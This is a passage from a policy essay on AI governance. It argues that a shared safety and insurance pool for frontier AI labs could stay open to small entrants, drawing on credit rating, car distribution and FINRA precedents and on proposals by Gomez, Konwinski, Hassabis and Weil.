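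Gomez relies on two precedents. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave three credit rating agencies a special status and published no criteria for earning it. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later, still only three agencies had the status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

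The first precedent is a little less clear-cut than he suggests, because the SEC recognised several more agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s before mergers brought the number back to three. It still shows how official recognition can protect companies when no outsider knows how to qualify for it.

Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument. Cohere sells its models to governments and companies that want to depend less on Silicon Valley, and it has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at roughly $20 billion. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar argument from a research perspective in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He warns of a "permissioned frontier" that scientists can reach only by joining one of a few secretive labs. If AI is as dangerous as those labs say,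 he argues, more outside researchers should be looking for its faults.

The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that exempting models behind the frontier avoids the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back smaller competitors. The exemption only partly answers that charge, because a start-up would face the tests once it began to compete with the companies that pay for the body. Hassabis's proposal to give independent experts a majority on the board and include representatives of open-source developers answers it better, though much would depend on who appointed the experts.

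A pool would have a different bias from a testing body. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) criticizes the FRONTIER Act, which would have the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. He argues that an auditor that depends on a lab for repeat business will tend to be lenient, as the credit rating agencies were. Pool members have their own money at stake, so they have good reason to be strict with each other. They may be too strict with a newcomer, because it is both a possible liability and a competitor.

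### Ways to keep the pool open

The pool could admit any lab that met published terms. Congress made this change for credit rating agencies in 2006 by setting out how they could register. About ten agencies are now registered, yet the three largest still issue around 95% of ratings. The published terms removed a legal barrier but gave customers no reason to switch. An AI pool could go further and accept every lab that the law requires to join, just as many American states make car insurers take a share of the drivers no insurer wants. Members would then have to manage a dangerous newcomer through the price they charged it and the safety conditions they set. If a lab was too dangerous to cover at any price, a public authority should stop it, not the pool.

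Charges that rise with risk would help small labs most if the pool also paid for its basic inspections from common funds. Suppose inspections cost $120 million a year across all members. A lab with 1% of the total weight would pay $1.2 million towards them, far less than the $20 million it might spend alone. But the pool can only base charges on risk if someone can measure it. Weil would base insurance premiums on training compute, test results and how widely a lab releases its models, and expects insurers to charge extra when they cannot judge the risk. New labs would often pay that extra because they have the shortest records. He also expects premiums to reflect extreme catastrophes poorly, since an insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has little more at stake than an auditor. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Publication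 would let a small lab check whether the pool had judged it by the same standard as its larger rivals.

The pool's board could include labs outside the pool, open-source developers and representatives of possible victims. FINRA reserves board seats for small brokers as well as large ones, and its public members outnumber its industry members. Outsiders would probably notice when a proposed standard happened to suit one company's product. But members would resist giving outsiders control over assessments, because they would be voting on how to spend money they had not contributed. A reasonable compromise is to let outsiders vote only on admission and safety standards. The pool could also publish the safety lessons from its incident reports after removing commercial secrets. Similarly, new European rules in 2002 gave independent garages access to car manufacturers' technical information.

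A lab that the pool refused, or admitted on terms it could not meet, should be able to appeal to somebody other than its competitors. A broker that FINRA refuses to admit, for example, can ask the SEC to review the decision. The reviewers would need enough technical knowledge to challenge the pool's experts. Appeals can also be slow, and a lab that waits a year for a decision could fall a whole generation of models behind. A statute could shorten the wait by admitting the lab provisionally once it had posted its security, unless the pool persuaded the reviewers within 30 days that the lab's model was too dangerous to sell.
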